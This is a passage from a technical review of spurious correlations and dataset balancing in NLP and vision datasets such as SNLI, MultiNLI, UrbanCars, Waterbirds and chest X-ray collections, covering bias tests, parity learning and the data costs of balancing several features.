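Gardner and colleagues suggest only that the results look similar, not that people literally collect data this way. Collecting more examples from the same source doesn't help, because the probability stays at 1/(2 − r). Using more annotators helps if their biases differ, but habits they share or pick up from the same instructions don't average out.

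### A test for biased words

To find such words in an existing dataset, Gardner and colleagues calculate

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. In SNLI, which has three labels, p₀ is 1/3. The result is the size of the deviation in standard errors. For the counts that Poliak and colleagues published, z is about 12 for "sleeping" and 7.5 for "cat".

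SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, so some will deviate a lot by chance. The researchers therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With a starting level of 0.01, z has to exceed about 5 for significance.

Common words reach this threshold with much weaker correlations than rare words do. A word that occurs 100 times needs a conditional label probability above 0.57, while one that occurs 10,000 times needs only 0.36. A word that occurs fewer than 13 times can't reach the threshold even if it always appears with the same label.

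In the two-label model of biased collection, the expected z after n occurrences is r√n/(2 − r). It reaches 5 after 225 occurrences if r is 0.5, after about 9,000 if r is 0.1, and after about 990,000 if r is 0.01, so any bias will become detectable in a large enough dataset. As a dataset grows, more correlations become detectable, but they don't get stronger. Gardner and colleagues' conclusion that datasets deviate more from competency problems as they grow therefore holds only for the number of detectable correlations.

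Even weak correlations seem to influence models. In SNLI, the words with the highest z include ordinary words such as "to" and "for", which are correlated with the label "neutral". The researchers gave single words to a model trained on SNLI and compared, for each label, the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words. A single word is a very unnatural input, so the effect may be different in full sentences.

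### Searching for informative pairs

The 28,000 words form about 392 million pairs and 3.7 trillion triples. A computer can test 392 million pairs without much trouble, and the Bonferroni threshold for z rises only from about 5 to 6.6. The bigger problem is that most pairs are too rare to test. A pair has to occur at least 22 times to reach the new threshold, and many pairs never occur. If each of SNLI's 550,000 examples contained 20 different words, and therefore 190 pairs, the dataset would contain about 105 million pairs in total. Even if no pair occurred twice, almost three quarters of the possible pairs would be missing.

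Another approach is to test only plausible patterns. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model suggest patterns after reading examples from MultiNLI without their labels. The model wrote each pattern as a short piece of code that returns yes or no for any pair of sentences. Removing duplicates and faulty code reduced the 625 suggestions to 172. With three labels, that meant 516 tests instead of hundreds of millions. The researchers repeated the tests on separate data and selected ten patterns.

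Some of the ten combine several clues. The table compares a pattern based only on the hypothesis with two narrower ones that also depend on the premise.

| Pattern | Share of matching examples that are contradictions | Share of contradictions that match |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis has a negation word | 53% | 31.6% |
| Hypothesis has "no" or "none", premise has "there", "was", "is" or "are" | 72% | 4.2% |
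| Hypothesis has "never", "none" or "no", premise has "always", "all" or "every" | 83% | 1.0% |

As in the logic puzzles, the combinations predict the label better and are much rarer. If coverage is preserved, these figures imply a k of at least 1.4 for negation alone and at least 3.9 for the pattern with "always". The second figure is rough because 1% of the contradictions in the balanced sample of 5,000 examples is only about 17.

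The researchers then checked whether models use the patterns. They had a language model rewrite examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and measured how the predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive training, relied on six. The test did not confirm that either model relied on the pattern with "always", although that pattern predicted the label best. Removing it still lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by about 7 points, as much as removing some of the confirmed patterns did, so there may have been too few examples to tell.

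This kind of search can find informative combinations but can't show that none remain. It covers only what the language model generates and a short piece of code can express, which excludes most differences of topic and style.

### Balancing too little and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky extend the argument about "amazing" to combinations of words. Context can reverse the meaning of a phrase just as it can that of a word, so correlations between phrases and labels are spurious too. They illustrate this with a training set of four short reviews. The last three columns, which are not in their table, show the reviews as ones and zeros.

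| Review | Label | "not" | "good" | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very good | positive | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| very bad | negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not good | negative | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| not bad | positive | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced for single words. But a model can still get all four reviews right by memorising the pairs. A model that has learned that "very good" means positive will misjudge "not very good", and it can only guess when a review just says "good". Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that balancing single words is not enough.

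Their example of balancing too much is the XOR function, whose label is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Balancing the pair as well as the single inputs would require each of the four input combinations to appear equally often with each label, so the inputs would no longer predict the label and a model would have nothing to learn.

The last three columns of the table show that the four reviews are also an XOR function. Here the pairs are the whole task, whereas in the other example they are a shortcut. A model that memorises the four reviews gives the same answers on them as one that has learned how "not" changes meaning. Counting labels therefore cannot distinguish the two models, but testing them on a new review such as "not very good" can.

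Longer reviews allow builders to balance pairs without contradictory labels. For example, adding the negative review "not very good" makes the pair "very good" less informative. The label then depends on three words, and balancing the triples requires even longer reviews. This can continue only up to the length of the longest text in the dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that balancing every combination up to that length leaves no signal, because each complete text would need both labels equally often. They leave open whether balancing up to some intermediate level would remove all the spurious correlations and still leave enough to learn from.

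Their argument applies fully only when every part of the input counts as a feature to balance. Zhang and colleagues wanted to balance only summary statistics, such as the number of rules, so the facts and rules themselves could still determine the label. But if dataset builders balanced enough of these statistics to identify individual puzzles, they would have the same problem, because each puzzle has only one correct label.

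### Learning without simple correlations

A dataset can contain enough information to determine the right rule and still be very hard to learn from. The standard example is parity, which extends XOR to more inputs. Each example is a string of n random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in s particular positions is odd. The learner doesn't know which positions matter. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the parity of any other set of positions has no correlation with the label. A learner who guesses all but one of the positions correctly therefore gets no sign of being close.

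A few dozen examples are usually enough to identify the right 5 positions out of 128, so lack of data is not the difficulty. There are about 265 million possible choices, and each example rules out about half of those that remain. If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations, finds the answer quickly.

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that most reduces the average error. For parities, this direction is almost the same whichever positions matter. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that the influence of the correct function on the gradient shrinks in proportion to the number of mutually uncorrelated functions it could be. It concludes that gradient-based methods cannot learn random parities in a reasonable number of steps.

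A slight imbalance in the inputs can determine whether a network learns a rule. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, trained a small network on the parity of 5 bits out of 128. When zeros and ones were equally common, training failed completely. When each bit was 1 with a probability of 0.6, the network learned the parity perfectly. The imbalance gives each relevant bit a correlation of only about 0.0016 with the label, but the parity of any four of the five has a correlation of 0.2. Balancing a dataset removes such correlations, some of which may lead a model to the correct rule.

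Learning a parity quickly becomes harder as the number of relevant bits grows. In theory, when the labels contain some noise, the number of computational steps gradient descent needs grows roughly as n^s, where n is the total number of bits and s is the number of relevant ones. Barak and colleagues found that many kinds of network could learn the parity of two to four bits out of as many as 30 within 100,000 training steps, usually after a long period with no visible progress.

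Larger parities are much harder to learn. Older proofs showed only that every method of this type fails on some parity. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that a standard network with one hidden layer fails on any given large parity unless the number of training steps is exponential in s. Their proof covers a form of gradient descent with added random noise, and with typical settings it applies only when s is in the hundreds.

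Teaching the intermediate steps makes the problem much easier, because a long parity is a series of XORs. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer can learn large parities if it trains on the intermediate results in stages. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested small transformers on similar tasks that require combining up to 128 operations in order. Models that learned to write down every intermediate result solved inputs of all lengths, while those that learned only the final answers did well on short inputs but failed on long ones.

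Parity is an extreme case. In a competency problem, no single word correlates with the label, but pairs and longer phrases can still be informative, and real sentences are very different from random bits. The results do not show how much harder learning becomes on an ordinary dataset with balanced words.

### Which correlations to remove

Builders who can't balance everything have to choose what to balance, and researchers use several criteria for calling a correlation spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviewed how publications in the field use the term. In 44% of them the concern was that the correlation would not hold for new data, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it was harmful, and in 18% that a person would not use it. Some gave more than one reason.

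In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects to treating all words alike. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive sentiment in a set of restaurant reviews. Reviewers who dislike pizza are easy to imagine, but reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult are much harder to imagine. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" also leaves the sentiment the same, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

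*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) requires a model's prediction to stay the same when someone changes an irrelevant part of the input. Under this requirement, "pizza" should have no effect on the prediction, but "amazing" may. The paper connects the requirement to how well models perform on data from other sources.

Eisenstein also shows how artificial a dataset would have to be to make every word uninformative. In a small invented grammar, each sentence names a food, says that it "is" or "isn't" something, and ends with an adjective. Three conditions have to hold:

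1. Each food is equally common in positive and negative sentences.
2. "Isn't" is equally common in both.
3. Favourable adjectives are equally common in both.

Conditions 2 and 3 can both hold only if half of all sentences contain "isn't". Positive reviewers would have to write "isn't disappointing" as often as "is delicious". A larger grammar adds more conditions, so Eisenstein expects almost no realistic dataset to satisfy them all. Even in a dataset that did, where "isn't" would be uninformative on average, changing "is" to "isn't" would still reverse the sentiment of each sentence.

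In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) separate these cases with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing a feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would give it the label in question. In film reviews, the title "Titanic" scores low on both. "Not" often scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because its effect depends on the words around it.

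They argue that balancing makes a model indifferent to features like "Titanic", and their experiments support this. For words like "not", balancing can give the model more practice with rare combinations, but a good model still has to take the word into account. The number of rules in a logic puzzle is more like "not" than "Titanic". Extra rules can complete a proof, so even a perfect reasoner would answer "true" more often when there are more of them, but it is a mistake to answer from the number alone.

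Ravuru and Srivastava's results also suggest that sentiment words are a special case. They tested 13 patterns based on words such as "superb" and "stupid", all of which predicted the label well. Rewriting reviews without these words changed the predictions by less than one percentage point on average. But the rewritten reviews had to express the same sentiment in other words, so the test shows only that the model didn't depend on those particular words.

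### Default knowledge

Schwartz and Stanovsky think some correlations are worth keeping even though they sometimes mislead. If someone asks who the president of the United States is, the listener assumes the question is about the present. The answer changes if the conversation is about 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*. Similarly, people are usually happy to receive a gift, though not always. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that language users need such defaults because speakers leave much unsaid, and that a fully balanced dataset would prevent a model from learning them.

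They make an exception for social biases, such as associations between professions and gender, which they would prefer models not to learn. They also concede that balancing removes some spurious correlations, can improve generalisation, and lets training use less compute when it shrinks the dataset. They object to relying on balancing to remove all spurious correlations.

Those who want the correlations removed can reply that models often apply defaults with far too much confidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The sentence doesn't show whether the surprise was pleasant, but the model was 99.99% sure that the review was positive. Tools for explaining predictions ranked "great" or "surprise" among the most influential words. A model that used defaults sensibly would have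 been much less certain.

Builders can also add a default after training. If a model trained on balanced data gives a review even odds of being positive, and 80% of reviews on a website are positive, multiplying the odds by 4 restores the default for that website. If the share changes, builders can change the multiplier without retraining the model. This is simple for the overall share of positive reviews, but restoring the defaults for combinations of words would require the odds for each combination, and most combinations are too rare to measure those odds.

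## What balancing has achieved on text and image data

Balancing has achieved its best results on datasets with one known spurious feature. Idrissi and colleagues compared it with more elaborate methods on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They scored each model by its worst-group accuracy, its accuracy on the combination of label and feature value where it performs worst, such as blond men in CelebA.

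Two of the other methods appear again in later studies. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) keeps all the data and gives more weight to the groups on which the model currently does worst. JTT ("just train twice") doesn't need group labels for the training examples. It trains one model briefly, then trains a second on data in which the examples the first model got wrong are repeated many times.

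| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Cutting to smallest group | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| GroupDRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Training with every group cut to the size of the smallest scored within 1.7 points of GroupDRO on average. On CelebA, training on 5,548 balanced photographs gave a better result than ordinary training on all 162,770. Training on the smaller datasets was also about seven times faster than GroupDRO.

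Reweighting did almost as well but was again prone to overfitting. Without early stopping and other strong safeguards, its average fell by 12 points, compared with 1.5 points for dropping examples.

MultiNLI is the exception, as the comparison by Chatterji and colleagues showed. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing does poorly there because few of the hypotheses contain a negation word. A model has to use other features for the remaining pairs, so balancing discards a lot of data to remove a minor clue.

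All these methods, including ordinary training, also needed some examples with known groups, which the researchers used to choose each model's settings and decide when to stop training. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for the method that drops examples and by 14.9 for GroupDRO. Builders therefore have to know what the spurious feature is and label at least some examples for it. Each further two-valued feature doubles the number of groups for which they need such examples.

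### Cars, backgrounds and fire hydrants

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to study two spurious features at once. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background with another object beside it, and the background and the object are the spurious features. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs. Country backgrounds include forest roads, and country objects include cows.

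The background and the object each match the label 95% of the time, independently of each other given the label. Of the 8,000 training pictures, 90.25% have both features matching the label, 4.75% have only the object matching, 4.75% have only the background matching, and 0.25% (20 pictures, ten for each label) have neither matching.

The earlier formulas show how much of this dataset balancing removes. For one feature, the odds are 19, so k is 10. When both features point to the same label, the odds are 19 × 19 = 361, and k rises to 181 if coverage must be preserved. If coverage may change, k stays at 10, but the background and the object point to different labels in 760 of the 800 remaining pictures. Cutting all eight groups to the size of the smallest leaves 80 pictures.

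Li and colleagues tested four methods that use labels for the spurious features. Two were GroupDRO and cutting every group to the size of the smallest. The third, domain-independent training, learns a separate output layer for each value of the spurious feature. The fourth, DFR (deep feature reweighting), retrains only the network's last layer on balanced data. They ran each method with labels for the background alone, the object alone, and both.

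In the table, "usual mix" is the accuracy on pictures with the same proportions as the training data. The last three columns give the difference from that accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both features are unusual.

| Features labeled | Method | Usual mix | Background unusual | Object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
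| Background | GroupDRO | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Background | Domain-independent | 94.7 | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Background | Smallest group | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Background | DFR | 97.4 | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Object | GroupDRO | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Object | Domain-independent | 94.2 | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Object | Smallest group | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
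| Object | DFR | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Both | GroupDRO | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Both | Domain-independent | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Both | Smallest group | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Both | DFR | 89.7 | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

Every method that corrected for only one feature widened the gap for the other. Balancing the background removed the background gap but raised the object gap from 11.2 to 36.4 points. Balancing the object quadrupled the background gap.

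All four methods avoided the problem when they had labels for both features. But cutting every group to the size of the smallest lowered accuracy on the usual mix from about 93% with one feature balanced to 71.1% with two, because the training set shrank from 800 pictures to 80. Domain-independent training used all 8,000 pictures and reached 89% even when both features were unusual, so twenty exceptions were enough for a method that kept the rest of the data.

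Methods that try to guess the feature labels had a different problem. JTT, for example, relies on the mistakes of a partly trained model, and those mistakes changed with the amount of training. After one pass through the training data, an ordinary model's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%, but after two passes both figures were about 71%. When JTT's first model was trained for one pass, the background gap narrowed to 8.1 points and the object gap widened to 13.3. With two passes, the background gap was 23.3 points and the object gap was 5.3.

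A few methods that used no feature labels widened neither gap, but most of these barely helped. The exception was the researchers' own method, which trains on edited pictures and kept all three gaps below 6 points.

### Lost help or greater reliance

Li and colleagues interpret the wider gaps as greater reliance on the feature that was not balanced. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers an explanation in which that reliance need not change.

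In Alavi's simplified model, each feature adds its weight to the total if it points to the right label and subtracts it if it is misleading. Suppose the car has a weight of 3, the background 2 and the object 4. If only the object is misleading, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 and the answer is right. Once the background no longer counts, the total falls to 3 − 4 = −1 and the answer is wrong, because the object's weight is still 4 and the background no longer offsets part of it. If both features are misleading, removing the background raises the total from −3 to −1, but the answer is still wrong.

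The UrbanCars results fit this account. With ordinary training, accuracy was about 82% when only the background was unusual and 28% when both features were. After the researchers balanced the object by cutting groups, these figures were 33% and 31%, because the object no longer helped or hurt accuracy. If the model still relied on the background as much as before, one would expect both figures to fall between 28% and 82%, as they did.

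However, removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, analysed linear models with more features than training examples. When two spurious features are correlated, such a model can put weight on both. Removing one then increases the weight on the other, from 2/3 to 1 in one of their examples. They saw a small effect of this kind in a model that predicted whether people in CelebA photographs were wearing lipstick. Removing hair colour as an extra input reduced the model's accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%.

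Alavi also proves, for the simplified model, that worst-group accuracy never falls as more spurious features lose their correlation with the label. Builders don't have to remove all of the spurious features, because the model classifies every group correctly once the genuine feature outweighs the remaining spurious ones combined.

In one version of the model, each feature's weight is its weight of evidence. A genuine feature that is right 99.9% of the time has a weight of 6.9, and a spurious feature that matches the label 95% of the time has a weight of 2.9. The genuine feature outweighs two such spurious features but not three, so if there were three, balancing one would be enough. Real networks often give simple spurious features more weight than this, because such features are easier to learn.

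### Four features at once

Alavi tested the theory on pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial spurious features: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each feature matched the label 95% of the time. The training set had 8,000 pictures, half of cats and half of dogs.

Because a program added these features, Alavi could also randomise them in every picture. Like balancing, this breaks their correlation with the label, but it discards no data. It can therefore show whether training fails because the network cannot learn the task without the spurious features or because the data contain too few exceptions.

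The table gives worst-group accuracy for this dataset, for UrbanCars, and for a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second spurious feature. In the last row, a procedure that Alavi designed chose which features to randomise, and it found all the spurious ones.

| Method | Waterbirds with watermark | UrbanCars | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious features | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ordinary training | 66.5 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
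| JTT | 83.1 | 71.2 | 0.2 |
| GroupDRO | 85.6 | 80.5 | 34.4 |
| DFR | 89.6 | 86.9 | 43.6 |
| Features randomised | 98.2 | 94.1 | 71.3 |

The methods that use group labels still worked fairly well with two spurious features, but with four they did worse than guessing on the worst group. The network could have done better, since randomising the features gave 71.3%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. Alavi attributes the failure to groups with almost no training examples.

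All four features mislead in 0.05⁴ of the pictures, or about six in a million, so a set of 8,000 would contain 0.05 such pictures on average. About four pictures in the set would have at least three misleading features. When all four features point to the same label, the odds are 19⁴ and k is about 65,000. Building a jointly balanced set of 8,000 pictures with the same coverage would therefore require sampling about 520 million.

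Randomising only some of the features had mixed effects, as the theory predicts. When one feature indicated the right label and another indicated a wrong one, randomising the helpful feature lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. In another test, Alavi randomised four of eight features. Accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading, so the network did not learn to ignore those features by learning to ignore the randomised ones.

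The conditions were unusually harsh because the features were strong and easy to see, and the network had not been pretrained on images. The losses were much smaller on the Waterbirds photographs, where the network was pretrained. Randomising the background there lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%.

Results also vary between studies. On UrbanCars, DFR scored at least 86.9% on every group in Alavi's tests, but Li and colleagues found that it scored only about 45% when both spurious features were unusual.

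### X-rays from two hospitals

Enlarging a dataset can accidentally create a spurious feature. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four public collections from different hospitals. For each pair of hospitals, they compared training on one hospital's images with training on both and tested the models on images from both. In 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diagnoses, adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy.

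The reason appears to be that diseases are more common in some collections than in others. In one collection, 6.8% of the images show pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in another. In the combined data, the hospital therefore helps to predict the disease. Networks can easily recognise the hospital. Given a patch of just 8 × 8 pixels, one network identified which of the four hospitals the image came from 73% of the time. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose where the hospital predicted the right diagnosis and fell where it predicted the wrong one.

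Compton and colleagues balanced the data by dropping images without the disease from the hospital where the disease was rarer, until both hospitals had the same disease rate. This can discard much of the data, and in the pneumonia example it would keep only about 21,700 of the second collection's 113,000 images.

Balancing improved the result in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had made it worse, but training on both hospitals then beat training on one in only 33 of these. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital's data had helped, probably because it discarded useful images. When the researchers kept the training set size fixed, the share of cases in which training on balanced data from two hospitals did worse than training on one fell from 27% to 16%.

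Lost data cannot explain that remaining 16%. The researchers cite earlier theoretical work showing that balancing can fail when the spurious feature is only partly visible in the input. Suppose that a disease and one hospital's scanner both make images brighter. A network can correct for the scanner's effect if it can identify the scanner from the image. Otherwise, its best prediction of whether the disease or the scanner made an image bright depends on how often the two occur together, which may change. One diagnosis, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), provides weak evidence for this explanation. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, and the hospital could be identified least reliably from those networks' internal representations, 93% of the time instead of 99%.

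Accuracy was also low throughout. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%, probably because the disease is rare, even when both hospitals have the same rate of it, and the networks missed most cases.

### What a model keeps after balancing

Removing a spurious feature can make a model less accurate, even if the feature is independent of the label. Khani and Liang show how this happens when there are too few examples to determine the right rule. Suppose the correct answer is 2a + 2b, where a and b are genuine features, and a spurious feature s equals a + cb for some number c. The only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so s is 1 and the answer is 2.

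Many combinations of weights fit this example. The models they study choose the one with the smallest sum of squares:

- Without s, the model gives a a weight of 2 and b a weight of 0.
- With s, it gives a and s a weight of 1 each, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Since s contains b multiplied by c, b now has an effective weight of c.

The true weight of b is 2. If c is between 0 and 4, the model with the spurious feature s is closer to the truth, and removing s makes predictions worse when b varies.

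In this setting, knowing how the spurious feature relates to the label is provably almost never enough to predict whether removing the feature will help. Even if the feature and label are independent in both training and testing, removal can lower the error on one test set and raise it on another. The outcome also depends on the genuine features. In addition, the model can still give some weight to a balanced feature.

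One experiment on real photographs compared a model that received the spurious feature as a separate input with one that did not. Both models saw the same photographs. In the lipstick task, where the spurious feature was earrings, withholding it lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both lipstick and earrings, but rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for those with only earrings, which makes withholding the feature worthwhile for someone concerned about the worst group. The training set had only 1,000 labeled examples, and in a similar experiment with handwritten digits, more data narrowed the difference between the models. Balancing a dataset by dropping examples leaves less training data, which can widen that difference.

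A model may also still represent a feature that it no longer misuses. Joshi and colleagues compared two features in MultiNLI. The first was a pair of exclamation marks, which they added to the end of a quarter of the hypotheses; 90% of those hypotheses had the label "neutral". The second was word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. After training a model on balanced data, they trained a simple classifier to detect each feature from the model's internal representation.

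Balancing made the exclamation marks much harder to detect. A score for how easily the classifier could find them fell from 47.6 to 10.2. The score for word overlap barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.6. A good model has to take word overlap into account, as it does the word "not", so the nearly unchanged score doesn't necessarily mean that balancing failed. Deleting word overlap from the representation made the model much worse at the task.

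Balancing the labels did not make performance equal for all values of such a feature either. A model trained only on high-overlap pairs, with every label equally common, did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially when the first sentence implied the second. Those pairs often require knowledge of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold, which the model had little chance to learn from high-overlap pairs.

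The choice of test also affects how serious a shortcut appears. A model trained on ordinary MultiNLI data was tested on pairs with high overlap where the premise does not imply the hypothesis. It scored 93.6% on such pairs from MultiNLI and 56.2% on those from HANS, a test set designed to expose this shortcut. HANS also contains grammatical constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so not all of the difference comes from the shortcut.

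### How biased real datasets are

Researchers deliberately built strong spurious correlations into UrbanCars and Waterbirds. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Debiasing* that the correlations in real datasets are usually weaker or affect fewer examples. If so, balancing those datasets should require changing less data.

A feature value counts as biased here if the KL divergence between the labels of the examples with that value and the labels of the whole dataset exceeds a threshold. The prevalence of bias is the share of examples that have a biased value. At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence was 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO (a large collection of photographs), 0.15 for race and predicted risk in COMPAS (a dataset about criminal reoffending), and 1 for the artificial benchmarks. With two equally common labels, a divergence of 0.1 corresponds to a minority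 share of about 0.29, or a k of only 1.7.

Benchmarks are unusual because both values of a feature can be strongly biased only if the feature and the label are about equally common. If half of all photographs show a man and 1% show a skateboard, even if every skateboard appears with a man, seeing a man raises the chance of a skateboard only from 1% to 2%.

Real datasets differ widely, however. By the same measure, the group counts from Idrissi and colleagues give a prevalence of about 0.07 for negation words in MultiNLI and 0.42 for gender in CelebA.

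Balancing discards less data when biases are rare, but only if coverage may change. Otherwise the most skewed cell determines k, no matter how small that cell is. Balancing can also bring little benefit. In MultiNLI, cutting every group to the size of the smallest discarded about 96% of the pairs and raised worst-group accuracy by 1.3 points.

A rare bias can still lower accuracy substantially when conditions change. Li and colleagues found that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard image collection, carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on all the test pictures, the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, although cartons are only one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Training on pictures with altered textures made the network less dependent on texture but more dependent on the watermark for identifying cartons. Li and colleagues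 could not test balancing on these features because ImageNet has no labels for them.

Kuang and colleagues measured one feature at a time, so their results do not show how quickly the amount of data needed grows when builders balance several together. Even weak features can require a lot of data in combination, as in the earlier example of ten features that each match the label 70% of the time. But natural features also overlap. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) studied gender, age and beards as possible spurious features for hair colour in CelebA. Nearly everyone with a beard is a man, so once builders have balanced gender, balancing beards as well probably requires much less additional data than a third independent feature would.

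## Ways to lower the cost

Balancing several features together takes less data when the features overlap, but dataset builders can't count on overlap. They can reduce the data needed by dropping one of the assumptions behind k: that every example comes from the same fixed source, that each example counts once, that all the features need balancing, that a model must train on every combination of features, or that the whole model must train on balanced data.

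### Filling each cell separately

With a fixed source, the most skewed cell determines k. While the builders wait for enough examples in that cell, most of the examples they draw belong to cells that are already full. A generator that can set the features before it creates an example avoids this waste, because the builders can fill one cell at a time and stop when it is full.

A cell with minority share m still takes 1/(2m) draws per finished example, but only for the places in that cell. The overall number of draws per finished example, k, is therefore the average of 1/(2m) over all cells, weighted by their frequency, instead of the maximum. In the invented set of 100 photographs, half show grass. The cell with grass takes 5 draws per finished photograph and the cell without grass takes 2.5, so k falls from 5 to 3.75.

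The saving is larger for the independent features that each match the label 70% of the time. The new growth rate follows from a short calculation:

1. Take one combination of feature values. Let a be its probability under the label that it favours and b its probability under the other label.
2. If the labels are equally common, the combination has frequency (a + b)/2 and minority share b/(a + b). It therefore adds (a + b)²/(4b) to the average.
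3. With many features, the largest part of this is a²/(4b).
4. The sum of a²/b over all combinations is (0.7²/0.3 + 0.3²/0.7)^d ≈ 1.76^d.

Each added feature multiplies the cost by about 1.76 in the long run, compared with 2.33 for a fixed source. The table gives the exact values of k.

| Number of features | Fixed source, coverage preserved | Cell by cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
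| 5 | 35 | 9.4 |
| 10 | about 2,400 | 145 |

With ten features, a balanced dataset of 560,000 examples would take about 81 million draws instead of 1.3 billion. The number of draws still grows exponentially with the number of features, and the method saves little when the most skewed cells are also the most common. In UrbanCars, about 90% of the pictures are in such cells, so k would fall only from 181 to 164.

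The Rule-Priority program would be easy to adapt because it already picks how many facts and rules to use before it writes a puzzle. Puzzles with 80 rules would take about seven draws for each one kept, while those with 38 rules would take only about one. To control the branching factor as well, the program would have to choose the rule lengths in advance. The method can't help with features nobody has thought of, or with cells where one label is impossible.

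### Creating the rare examples

A generator that chooses the label first, as the Label-Priority sampler does, doesn't have to reject draws for having the wrong label. But other features can still predict the label. In Vompa and Tammet's puzzles, the number of rules predicted it even better under Label-Priority than under Rule-Priority.

The builders would have to choose the label and the number of rules together, then construct a puzzle that has both. The construction could still leave its own traces. BERT transferred poorly from Label-Priority to Rule-Priority, which suggests that it had learned something specific to how the Label-Priority program works.

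Another approach is to pair each existing example with a close match that has a different label, either by editing the original or by finding a similar example, as with the second images in VQA 2.0. With two labels, these pairs balance every feature the two examples share and every combination of those features, including combinations the builders never considered. This takes one new example per original, however many features there are, so the number of examples needed no longer grows exponentially.

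In the puzzle about whether Alice is proud, an editor could likewise change Rule 2 from "If calm, then brave" to "If shy, then brave". The proof then fails and the label becomes "false". The number of facts, the number of rules and the branching factor stay the same, so a model can't use them to tell the two puzzles apart.

The features that the edit changes remain unbalanced. If the builders made all their unprovable puzzles by breaking one rule in a proof, these puzzles would contain an unusual number of almost complete proofs, and a model might learn to detect those. Editing some unprovable puzzles to make them provable would reduce the problem.

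The new label also has to be determined. Forward chaining does this automatically for the puzzles, but photographs and sentences usually need human work. Alavi's pictures of cats and dogs didn't, because a program had added the spurious features.

### Giving rare examples more weight

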